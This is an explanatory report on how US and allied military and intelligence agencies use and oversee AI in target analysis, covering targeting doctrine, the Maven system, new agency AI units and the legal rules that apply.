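# Oversight of AI-assisted analysis and targeting in military and intelligence agencies that have created dedicated AI units

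## How intelligence becomes a target, and what AI does in the process

Military targeting is choosing what to attack, with which weapon and for what purpose. Most of it is intelligence work. Before a commander orders a strike, somebody has to establish what a building is, who uses it and what stands next to it. In 2026 US intelligence agencies reorganised around artificial intelligence, in part to get this information to combat units faster, but the steps that take time are very often the ones that catch mistakes.

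*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine for the US armed forces, gives a detailed public account of those steps. Commanders must follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. The doctrine describes a cycle of six phases: setting objectives, developing targets, analysing which weapons would work, deciding, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Staffs often run several phases at once, so any account of them in sequence simplifies the process.

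### From photograph to strike

A hypothetical walled compound outside a port town has two warehouses, a fuel tank and, in one corner, a low building with its own gate to the street. Satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency show lorries arriving at night. The National Security Agency (NSA) has intercepted a call in which a man at the compound asks when the missiles are coming. Both agencies are collecting intelligence for an objective that the commander of the operation has already set, such as stopping the enemy's navy from closing a strait. Setting the objective first guards against what the Joint Chiefs call "simply servicing a list of targets", which means bombing targets just because they are available.

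An analyst, perhaps at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), now has to work out what the compound is for. Its size, shape and location are visible from above, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that functional characteristics "are often difficult to discern" and take inference as well as known facts. The lorries and the call suggest that there are missiles in the warehouses, but the analyst learns nothing from them about the low building, which is a clinic. The analyst should catch a mistaken identity at this step, and if that fails, most of the later checks start from a false premise.

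The analyst's finding goes into the targeting database, the authoritative record of known sites and their functions. In the 2018 doctrine this is the Modernized Integrated Database, which replicates continuously between hundreds of nodes on networks of different security levels. Sharing one record should keep commands from planning with conflicting lists, but replication also spreads errors. An uncorrected entry preceded the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, according to officials interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

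The next step is target development, in which targeteers (military targeting specialists) establish the site's military function and document why forces may lawfully attack it. They start from the system that the site belongs to, here the enemy's coastal missile force, and assess how much losing these warehouses would hurt that force and how quickly it could replace them. *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, in Popular Science, quotes questions of this kind from a 2016 manual, including how the adversary would react to the loss. The answers go into an electronic target folder. A certified analyst measures the exact points where the weapons should land, so that a precise weapon is not sent to the wrong spot. Aftergood's *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (2016) notes that the manual warns in bold type that, in extreme cases, carelessness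 at this stage can do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

Target development can also include a second opinion, known as vetting, from intelligence agencies such as the DIA, the NSA and the CIA. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call vetting optional, although a reader of Popular Science might think every target goes through it. They intend it for sites that have a high risk of misidentification or both civilian and military uses, and they argue that vetting everything would overwhelm the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky cases. This is reasonable given how scarce analysts are, but it means the commander has to suspect a mistake before the agencies look for one. The agencies can then tell the commander about the risk, but they cannot stop the strike.

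In validation, a separate step, a board checks whether the proposed target complies with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when forces may fire. If the compound passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some ways of attacking it are prohibited.

Staff also check the site against the no-strike list, which records hospitals, schools, embassies, places of worship and other places that forces may not attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction since replaced by a later edition, sets out the rules for this list and for estimating civilian harm. Under the 2015 text, each regional commander approves the list for his region. The DIA maintains the data on schools and on religious, cultural and diplomatic sites, and its medical intelligence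 centre maintains the data on health facilities.

The clinic should therefore be on the no-strike list, even though it stands inside a military compound. Staff must record a protected building in such a compound as a separate facility and assume that it serves its civilian function unless they have confirmed otherwise. The check is weak because the no-strike list is in the same database as the target lists. It will miss the clinic if nobody noticed the building or if somebody recorded it years ago as a guardhouse.

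Even if the clinic is on the list, the warehouses may still be a lawful target. Weaponeers work out how many munitions of which type would destroy the missiles. Analysts certified in estimating civilian harm then assess what the attack would do to the people next door, using five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are protected people or objects within reach of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method spare them and still destroy the missiles? How many civilian casualties should the commander expect? Is that harm excessive relative to the military gain, and does the decision belong at a higher level?

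The imagery behind the estimate should be no more than 90 days old, though the commander may extend this to 180 if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add in a footnote that the rule implies no standard for updating the database. An analyst can therefore use a recent image with a database entry that nobody has revised in years. Some commands also have a civilian harm mitigation team, which maps the civilians near a target and proposes less harmful options. The Los Angeles Times reported that this review had become routine in recent years but was never mandatory.

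A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises throughout and reviews both the choice of target and the forces planners assign to it. The lawyer's job is to catch an attack that would be unlawful on the facts as known, for instance because the likely deaths at the clinic are out of proportion to the value of the missiles. The lawyer depends largely on the folder for those facts. The commander then approves, rejects or amends the prioritised list of targets. If the expected harm exceeds the threshold for the region, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that no casualty figure alone decides the matter.

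After the order is given, planners and crews must still confirm that the target is where they expect it and that striking it serves the objective. If it becomes apparent that the site is no longer a lawful military objective, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Afterwards, assessment staff compare the damage with the plan, look for harm to anything else and recommend whether to strike again. Once approved, their reports can automatically update the databases used in targeting.

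This process assumes that the target will stay put. For a target that may soon move, such as a missile launcher that will drive off in twenty minutes, staff use a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The same general standards of diligence apply, but the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know less about such a target when they fire.

### Where AI enters

Computers were part of this process well before language models. The Joint Chiefs of Staff described the software in an appendix on automation, which they class as "decision support technology". The software searched the database, calculated the effect of a given weapon on a given target and passed approved lists to the units, but no single tool ran the whole process. The Joint Chiefs encouraged commanders to automate where possible. They also worried that staff would come to rely on the software in place of their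 own expertise, and that data would pass from machine to machine until the person using it no longer knew how good it was or whether a specialist had looked at it. Their example of the second concern was weather data, but it applies at least as well to the recorded function of a building.

AI does different things at different stages, and object detection comes early. A model trained on labelled images marks the lorries and the fuel tank in a photograph, and it can process far more pictures than analysts could view. Chatham House, in *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), cites a Ukrainian deputy defence minister's figure of more than 50,000 video streams a month from the front. Such a model is good at recognising shapes, but a picture may not show whether the building in the corner is used as a clinic or a guardhouse.

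Machine translation puts intercepted calls into the analyst's language, and triage software scores them so that the analyst first hears the ones most likely to be relevant. Mistranslation is an obvious risk, but a call scored too low is harder to notice because nobody knows to look for it.

Data fusion places the lorries, the call and the database entry at the same point on a map. Ranking software orders the candidate sites by type or importance, and other software proposes a unit and a munition for each. Language models can summarise the reports on the compound, answer questions about them or draft text for the target folder. Chatham House points out that these models predict likely words, so they will be right most of the time but not every time. Any errors they add to the folder will read as smoothly as the correct text.

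Some of these uses are AI for analysis, which helps people understand what is there. A decision-support system goes further and sorts, ranks or recommends, while a person formally decides. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Oversight of AI-assisted analysis and targeting concerns analysis and decision support.

Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), which commands US forces in the Middle East, has presented the AI tools in the Iran war as decision support. He said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. But this distinction is formal. An officer who accepts a recommendation within seconds, without opening the folder, has still made the final decision but may have checked nothing.

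### Maven

The best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which had a much narrower purpose. In 2017, a team at the US Department of Defense set out to use software to search drone footage of Middle Eastern battlegrounds for possible militant hideouts, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). This was object detection, which supports analysis. Palantir's later versions took in other kinds of data and began recommending actions, which moved Maven into decision support. NATO acquired a version in 2025.

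In late 2024, the system incorporated Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to Klare, commanders could then list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank the targets by strategic importance, and generate new lists from damage reports after a strike, all within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

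Maven now combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven did the work of eight or nine separate systems. As he described it, a commander sees radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications in a single picture and selects a target. Maven then identifies the unit best placed to strike and suggests a line of attack and a munition.

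Stanley was speaking at the vendor's own event, but people with less reason to promote the product agree about the speed. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, which includes judging how each one serves the operation's objectives. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review of the Minab strike told the Los Angeles Times that, before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, or roughly 340 a day. Outsiders still know little about how staff used Maven for any particular target.

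For the compound outside the port town, Maven would sit between the first intelligence reports and the final reviews, and the lawyer, the commander and the crew would still come after it. Less remains of the middle stage, where a targeteer used to check the warehouses against the objective and might have wondered about the low building with its own gate. Combining 150 inputs does not check whether any of them is accurate, and Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. After the Minab strike, the company nonetheless added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a proposed target and flags inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. One unnamed person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function has already caught some anomalies, but gave no figure for how many it has missed.

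## How agencies have set up dedicated AI units

Palantir makes Maven, but government staff have to buy such software, connect it to classified data and decide who may use it. More and more of them work in AI units, offices whose main task is to build, buy or run AI for the rest of an agency. The Pentagon has had such a unit since 2018, and the DIA set one up three months before a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told intelligence agencies to acquire and deploy AI faster. The memorandum can therefore be only part of the explanation for the US reorganisations of 2026, which ExecutiveBiz (2026), a trade publication for government contractors, presents as a response to it.

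### The NSA's five mission centres

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own codes. In early September 2026 its director, Army Gen. Joshua Rudd, told staff that he would reorganise the agency around five mission centres: China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. A mission centre is a division organised around a task or target, with its own chief. Rudd's announcement started a 30-day countdown, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*. Matishak's sources said the aim is to get intelligence to battlefields faster. Rudd, who spent decades in special forces and also heads US Cyber Command, had told senators in January that speed was his first priority.

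The Washington Post broke the story on 13 September. Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Spanish version of the Post's report, gives a fuller timetable. The chiefs of the new centres, known as mission directors, had until the end of September to give Rudd their designs. Implementation would start in mid-October, and the centres would reach "full operational capability", a military term meaning that each can carry out its required missions, by mid-January 2027. The plan allows about four months from announcement to completion, for an agency that probably employs more than 30,000 people.

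A former official told the Post that each mission director would in effect have the powers of an NSA deputy director. If so, the head of AI will be among the most senior people at the agency. The NSA was using AI well before this. Its staff have a desktop tool called Ask Mary, and the agency has worked around the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic to use the company's Mythos model. It also has an AI Security Center, which in May 2026 published advice on securing the connections between AI models and other software, according to the NSA's *News & Highlights*. Rudd has not said publicly whether the new centre will absorb these efforts, build tools for the other four centres or set rules for them.

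Much else was undecided in September. Matishak's sources said the mission centres would replace the existing directorates, but the Post could not establish whether they would replace them or be added above them. If they were added above, an analyst could have two chains of command. Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's elite hacking group, was due to move to global intelligence, but nobody could tell Matishak what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center or to the agency's relationship with Cyber Command, with which it shares staff resources and a campus.

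Rudd seems to have been frank about this. A current and a former official told Matishak that Rudd and his deputy, Tim Kosiba, knew the changes would "break things". The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* quotes a former official who told the Post that the leadership did not know how to make the changes and would "rush into reversible decisions" in case it was wrong. Reversible decisions make sense for someone who expects to make mistakes, but departures are harder to reverse. Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025) reported that the agency had already met its goal of shedding 2,000 staff. The same former official said that managers were now begging people, especially leaders, to return.

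Almost all of this comes from current and former officials who would not give their names. The NSA did not answer questions from the Post or from Matishak. The reports agree on the five centres and the January target, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, also expected work to begin in October. But the reporters may have shared some sources, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation. They differ on the AI chief. Matishak's sources said Rudd had chosen one and might tell staff as early as 14 September. One of the Post's sources said he was considering candidates for the director jobs, and others said he might recruit from outside the agency, which worried some insiders.

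On 2 November, Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026) described a hiring campaign running alongside the creation of the five centres. This is the best later confirmation that the plan was evidently still going ahead after its October start date, but it does not establish that any of the centres was working. The AI chief's name had apparently still not been made public, and there was no public sign that the January date had changed.

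### NSA21 and EVO25

The NSA last attempted something on this scale in 2016. Its director at the time, Adm. Michael Rogers, allowed two years for a reorganisation called NSA21, which created six new directorates. The NSA (2016) said it consulted widely beforehand through staff surveys, focus groups and hundreds of interviews. Rogers merged the people who spied on foreign networks with those who protected American ones so that each group could learn from the other.

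Officially, the reorganization went to plan, and the new structure reached full operational capability in December 2017. But in 2026 a former official told the Post that the work was still unfinished. Matishak found current and former officials who were angry about the reorganization years later and considered it a failure that had added to the bureaucratic confusion. In October 2019 the agency partly undid the merger by setting up a separate Cybersecurity Directorate with staff from several of the directorates Rogers had created.

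The NSA began EVO25 around the start of Trump's second term to consolidate its offices, but eventually abandoned it. According to Matishak, many people saw it as a way to keep the US DOGE Service, the administration's cost-cutting team, from imposing its own plan.

A declaration of full operational capability in January 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that Rudd's reorganisation has worked, because Rogers's team was able to make the same declaration about NSA21. Rudd's supporters could argue that NSA21 failed despite wide consultation and a two-year timetable, and that a short upheaval does less damage than a long one. Nobody can test that argument until the mission directors have been in charge for a while.

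### A hub at the Defense Intelligence Agency

The DIA analyses foreign armed forces and maintains part of the data behind the no-strike list. Its AI unit began as Task Force Sabre, a 25-person team with 12 months to spread the use of AI and speed up reform. On 1 March 2026 the agency turned the team into a permanent organisation, the Digital Modernization Accelerator. *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's Digital Modernization Accelerator for AI* (Edwards, 2026) relays an account that Kinney, the agency's chief AI officer, gave to the trade publication Breaking Defense.

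Kinney calls the arrangement "hub-and-spoke". Specialists in one central unit support the DIA's own directorates and the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces around the world. The reasoning is that few people understand both AI and classified networks. If every directorate had to find its own specialists, some would find none and others would duplicate each other's work.

The task force helped the DIA make six purchases in a year under "other transaction authority", which lets an agency agree terms with a supplier outside most of the usual procurement rules. One purchase took 40 days from the request for information to the signed award. Kinney also described ChatDIA, a chatbot for classified work that the agency first deployed in the autumn of 2025 and extended that December. In August 2026, according to ExecutiveBiz, he told a conference that the DIA was partway through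 a 90-day sprint to build an AI platform for the whole agency. The DIA was also adapting ChatDIA to the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other applications.

Kinney next wants to connect the DIA's existing applications and build agents on top of them. Agents are programs that carry out several steps of a task with limited supervision. An analyst who asks a chatbot a question sees the answer before using it, but an agent may pass the answer from one application to the next before anyone has seen it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff raised a similar concern in 2018, when they warned of data moving from machine to machine. Kinney speaks of semi-autonomous assistants to humans, but he has not specified at which steps a person would have to approve the result.

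### The CIA's Directorate of Mission Systems

The CIA has not announced an AI centre like the NSA's. Instead, its director, John Ratcliffe, narrowed the role of the directorate that runs the agency's technology. He explained the changes at a Washington conference held by Amazon Web Services, a CIA supplier. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* covers the speech. The Directorate of Digital Innovation was renamed the Directorate of Mission Systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. It is no longer responsible for offensive cyber operations or open-source intelligence, meaning information from public sources. Offensive cyber operations moved to the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which became a mission centre.

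Ratcliffe also announced a "data sprint" to standardise the CIA's data and make it easier to find and combine. This may matter more to analysts than the directorate's new name, since a model can only use records it can access and read. The sprint also raises a problem peculiar to spy agencies, which deliberately keep many of their records separate to protect the people who supplied them. Ratcliffe did not say who will decide which records a model may search for which users.

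The agency also reorganised its buying. Under a framework led by its chief procurement officer, Effie Fragogiannis, it wants to complete most purchases of commercial technology within six months. Ratcliffe, the director, said it had made nearly 400 purchases in the months since the launch, and that this many would previously have taken several years. The figure is his own and counts purchases whether or not the tools proved useful. A new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact.

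AI will reach CIA analysts mainly through software they already use. Michael Ellis, the deputy director, said at an event in April 2026 that the agency would put AI "co-workers" into its analytics platforms. They would help draft and edit judgements, sort incoming material and pick out trends for a person to review. According to ExecutiveBiz, Ellis said they would not do the thinking. But drafting and thinking may be hard to separate, because writing a judgement involves deciding which evidence belongs in it. If the software writes the draft, it has already made that selection, and the analyst would have to go back to the raw reports to notice what is missing.

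### The Pentagon's office, from 2018 to the Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon's central AI office has had three names and three reporting lines. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces it to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, created in 2018, which answered to the department's chief information officer and coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. In December 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks created its successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which reported directly to her. The CDAO combined the old centre with the department's digital service, its chief data officer and a large data platform called Advana. An official expected the new office to start with 200 to 300 people and about $500 million, according to Federal News Network's *DoD names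 CIO as acting official to deliver ‘end-to-end’ integration* (2022).

On 14 August 2025 Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, moved the office down a level, so that it reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the 2018 centre, thought the armed forces would read it as a sign that AI was no longer a priority. But an unnamed defence official argued in MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* that putting research and deployment under one chief would carry AI "from laboratory to battlefield" without additional layers of review.

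*Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage*, a January 2026 memo from the Department of War, puts the under secretary, who is also the department's chief technology officer, in charge of a group of six bodies that includes the AI office and the research agency DARPA. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he liked the rationale but thought the boundaries between the bodies were unclear and predicted friction. Mike Groen, his successor at the 2018 centre, agreed.

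Andrew Mapes, the AI office's acting principal deputy, denied that the move had sidelined it. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), he said that working under the technology chief let the office move much more quickly. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the office has stayed active. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a site where military and civilian staff can use commercial language models, and the CDAO has since counted a million users and nearly 40 million prompts. That is about 40 prompts per person, so many have probably only tried it. The Agent Network is more important for targeting. The office launched it with the command responsible for the Indo-Pacific, and it is supposed to deploy its first targeting agents within a year. Shanahan's fear that the office would fade has not come true so far, although his prediction of friction is harder to check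 from outside.

On 13 November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that its programmes, tenders and partnerships, including its support for Maven, would continue as before. Cameron Stanley, who has led the office since January, said it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". Some of its software had passed the prototype stage long before the renaming; Maven, for example, had been used in the Iran war.

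### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

The new name comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so it includes simple tools such as a program that counts lorries in a photograph. In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human, but the order sets no such threshold.

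The order does not require agencies to rewrite earlier regulations, contracts or grants, according to its text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The Marine Corps told its personnel in October that the name change does not affect the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use. The main effect on oversight so far is that anyone following a programme across the autumn of 2026 has to search for both terms, because statutes and older contracts refer to AI while new policy documents refer to SI. This could change, because the president's science adviser has 60 days from the order to propose a legal definition of SI and assess whether it should replace the current one.

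Trump also formed a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its leader and Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's AI office, as a member. Rudd reports to both Clayton and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Some of the officials who coordinate AI policy across the government therefore also supervise the units.

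### The American units side by side

| Unit | Reports to | Builds or advises | Data and money | Compliance staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA AI mission centre (planned) | A mission director, under Rudd | Not public | Not public; the NSA's budget is secret | Not public for the centre; the agency has its own offices |
| DIA Digital Modernization Accelerator | Not public | Builds tools and supports other units | Budget and authority over data not public | Not public |
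| CIA Directorate of Mission Systems | CIA leadership, as one of the agency's directorates | Runs data services, infrastructure and cybersecurity | Provides data services; budget secret | Not public |
| Pentagon Super Intelligence Office | Under Secretary Michael | Builds and supports tools; has also led on policy | Supports the War Data Platform; current budget unclear | Inside the office in 2022; present position unclear |

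Of these features, the reporting line is the easiest for outsiders to follow, and Congress can set it by law. It did so for the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces. Senior officials had complained that reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering reduced the unit's influence. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, Congress ordered the unit's director to report directly to the secretary of defense. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could consider doing the same for the AI office, or could ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to compare the alternatives.

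None of the four units appears to be purely advisory. The Pentagon's office has had the broadest remit, because Hicks put it in charge of shared software as well as the department's AI strategy and policy. An office with both jobs understands the tools it writes policy for, but it is also writing policy for its own products.

A unit that controls an AI tool does not always control the data the tool reads. When Hicks set up the CDAO, she aligned the chief data officer with it for daily work, but a 2019 law still required him to report through the chief information officer. In July 2026 the Pentagon gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order to integrate the War Data Platform, covering data operations, cybersecurity and the help desk, according to ExecutiveGov. These arrangements settle who runs the system, but whichever agency keeps a record must still correct it if, for example,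 a building on the map has become a school.

Funding for these units is harder to trace. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, but MeriTalk reported that this covered drones, ground vehicles and ships, and that only $200 million was specifically for AI and automation. A central office that holds a small share of the money may have to persuade the armed services where it cannot instruct them. Former officials told the Post about a proposed increase of several billion dollars for computing at the NSA, but Congress approves the agency's budget in secret, and nobody has said how much would go through the AI centre.

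The public record has the least information about compliance staff, who check whether a use of AI follows the law and the agency's policy. In 2022 the Pentagon put them inside its AI office. FedScoop's *Pentagon announces new leadership for chief digital, AI office* listed a head of Responsible AI and a chief of AI assurance, the field of testing whether systems perform as intended. Many senior leaders and technical staff left the office from the start of 2025. The office still promises secure and responsible systems in its description of its work, but does not identify there who checks them.

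The NSA21 structure spreads these people out. The compliance office is in the Engagement and Policy Directorate, while the general counsel and the civil liberties office are part of the director's office. The inspector general, who audits the agency, is a separate official whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. If mission centres do replace the directorates, the compliance office will have to move, and the reports on Rudd's plan do not mention where. Whether it is inside or outside the centres will affect how early its staff hear of a new tool and whether they report to the head of AI.

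### Britain and Israel

Britain separates two jobs that the Pentagon's office has combined. In its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), the Ministry of Defence gave the Defence AI Centre the task of helping the armed forces develop and adopt AI, and made the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit responsible for the policies that govern its use. The people who draft the policy therefore do not have to deliver the software, but both teams belong to the same ministry, so the arrangement does not provide independent supervision.

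Israel has separate bodies for AI development and targeting. In January 2025 its defence ministry announced an AI and Autonomy Administration to lead research and development for all branches of the armed forces. The army's targets division, formed in 2019, has hundreds of officers and soldiers and uses AI to recommend strikes (Davies, McKernan and Sabbagh, *‘The Gospel’: how Israel uses AI to select bombing targets in Gaza*, Guardian, 2023). Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the AI system produced 100 a day once the army switched it on in the war of May 2021.

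## The rules on AI-assisted analysis and targeting, and who enforces them

Under the law of war, an army has the same duties to the people near each target whether it produces 50 targets a year or 100 a day. States agreed on those duties long before anyone used software to rank targets. US agencies add their own directives on weapons, intelligence reports and data about Americans. Only a handful of recent texts deal specifically with AI, and they are among the easiest to withdraw because a president or a senior Pentagon official issued them and a successor can replace them.

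### Duties in an attack

The United States is a party to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which mostly protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands. The detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the US signed but never ratified. Many of those rules still bind the US as customary international law, the rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, says these include the definition of a military objective and the duty to take precautions. In its Law of War Manual, the Pentagon accepts the basic duties but not every detail of the protocol's wording.

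Under the duty of distinction, forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". In the hypothetical compound outside the port town, the missile warehouses meet this test but the clinic in the corner does not, even though it was a guardhouse when somebody last updated the database. The protocol requires forces to presume, in case of doubt, that a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school, is civilian. The Pentagon used to deny that this presumption was part of customary law, but in 2023 it rewrote the manual so that commanders presume civilian status unless the available information indicates otherwise.

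The duty of precaution requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians where possible. What is feasible depends on the time and resources they have. Just Security argues that the standard requires reasonably current data at the very least, particularly for a fixed site that nobody is hiding. Better software could make the duty more demanding. If comparing a database entry with last month's imagery takes a few seconds, a staff that skips the comparison will struggle to argue that it was not feasible.

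The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the commander expects civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. The commander judges this before the attack, using the information available at the time. An officer who believed that the clinic was an empty guardhouse would expect no civilian deaths and could approve the strike. The rule therefore gives the patients little protection if the earlier verification was poor.

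The United States also applies a good-faith standard, under which an honest and reasonable belief that the target is lawful satisfies the duty of distinction. Just Security adds that an honest but negligent belief does not make the strike lawful, although it may reduce the blame. With AI, the dispute will usually be about whether it was reasonable to rely on the output. The law of war does not specify how long an officer must spend on a recommendation or how many of its sources he must open. But according to the Pentagon's manual, the rules on attacks impose obligations on people, not on the weapons they use.

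### Targeting doctrine since 2018

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 targeting doctrine is out of date because the Joint Staff revised it in September 2024 and again in April 2026. The current text is unclassified but unpublished. Bloomberg reporters reviewed it, and their account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

Under the new edition, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects, timing and compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. The Joint Staff also wants them to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". In a new chapter on the future, it distinguishes current practice, in which humans initiate actions, from systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It accepts that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The Joint Staff concedes that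 relying on AI raises moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but the new edition does not include any.

Nobody outside the armed forces can enforce this doctrine. The April edition has new material on civilian harm, so a reader of the public 2018 edition may underestimate the care commanders are now supposed to take. Without the April text, outsiders cannot tell what "caution" would involve on a day with 340 strikes.

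### Directive 3000.09

The best-known US rule on human judgement, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to weapons. The current version dates from January 2023 and binds the whole department. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes the same wording. The department has deliberately left "appropriate" flexible, so the requirement sets no minimum time or number of approvals. Campaigners want a stricter standard, usually called meaningful human control.

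The directive requires a group of senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The directive itself exempts some types of weapons, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against a mass of incoming missiles.

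Maven appears to fall outside all of this. Suppose it recommends the warehouses, an officer accepts, and a cruise missile flies to the coordinates. The missile did not select the target, so it is not an autonomous weapon, and Maven is not obviously a weapon at all, since it fired nothing. The directive mentions software that cues or prioritises targets, but as a function of a semi-autonomous weapon system, where the test is whether an operator selects the target, as the officer did by clicking "accept".

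*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. It acknowledges that this would require a new definition, which supports the view that the current one leaves such software out. A new definition may be hard to agree on. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a rewrite and says the Pentagon's push to adopt AI has exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

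Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 in June 2026, with a deadline of 3 September. By mid-November there was no public sign of one, so the 2023 version is apparently still in force. Congress may learn of a change before the public does, since the fiscal year 2024 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to inform the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. A later act added an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* added a duty to report waivers. These duties all depend on the directive's categories or on lethal autonomy, and none would require the Pentagon to report a change in how Maven ranks buildings.

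### Rules for analysts

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for finished analysis. Congress ordered reforms of this kind in 2004, after the intelligence failures on the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons. The 2015 edition, with minor later amendments, still appears to apply. The directive binds the intelligence agencies, including the CIA, the NSA and the DIA.

Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty and keep evidence apart from assumptions. They must also consider alternative explanations and say when a judgement has changed. The directive defines words for probability as numerical ranges, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. A language model can write "likely" in a draft because the word fits the sentence. The directive does not exempt AI-drafted text, so the analyst would need grounds for that range before the report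 went out.

Supervisors and agency evaluators enforce these standards by reviewing reports, and analysts can take complaints about bias to an ombudsman. An official who receives a bad report can also complain, but nobody can sue over it. The standards suit written reports better than targeting databases. An analyst who writes three pages on the compound can explain that the only evidence about the low building is an old photograph. Someone who later reads a code for "guardhouse" in the database won't see that explanation, and won't know how old or limited the evidence is unless the record includes the date and source of the finding.

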